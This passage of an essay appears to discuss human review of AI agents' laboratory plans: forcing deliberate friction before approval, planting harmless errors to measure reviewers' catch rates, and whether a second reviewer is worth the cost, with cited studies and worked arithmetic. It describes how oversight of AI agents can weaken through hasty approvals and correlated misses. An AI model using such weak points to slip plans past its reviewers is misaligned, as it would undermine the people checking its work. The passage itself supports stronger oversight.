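The remaining requests need short summaries that state the consequences. The summary for a plate could start with the cost, the scarce material it will use up and what happens if nobody answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding some deliberate friction to keep reviewers engaged, rotating them between tasks and flagging low-quality approvals. One useful form of friction would be requiring the reviewer to type the highest concentration on the plate before the approval button works. An approval given four seconds after a ten-page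 plan arrives should be checked again.

A laboratory that tests its reviewers with planted errors must keep those errors from reaching the robot. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests in which reviewers receive harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. A laboratory could write its errors as *LABBench2* (2026) does, by having experts change one detail of a real protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. If one plan in 20 contained a planted error, the laboratory would have 20 results after 400 plans. A reviewer who caught 12 of the 20 errors would have an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 81%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who catches 5%.

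A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%, but two people with the same training may miss the same ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A missing control is also an omission, so a fixed checklist of required controls is safer than relying on a second reader to notice that one is missing.

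A second reviewer is poor value for routine plates. If two plates in 480 are flawed, as in the GPT-5 campaign, and each reviewer catches 60% of the flaws that reach them, the second review of a $3,000 plate saves an average of $3, which is less than the review costs. At the same rates, a second review of a set of patient samples worth $100,000 saves an average of $100, about six times its cost. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's verdict, because otherwise they may just repeat it.
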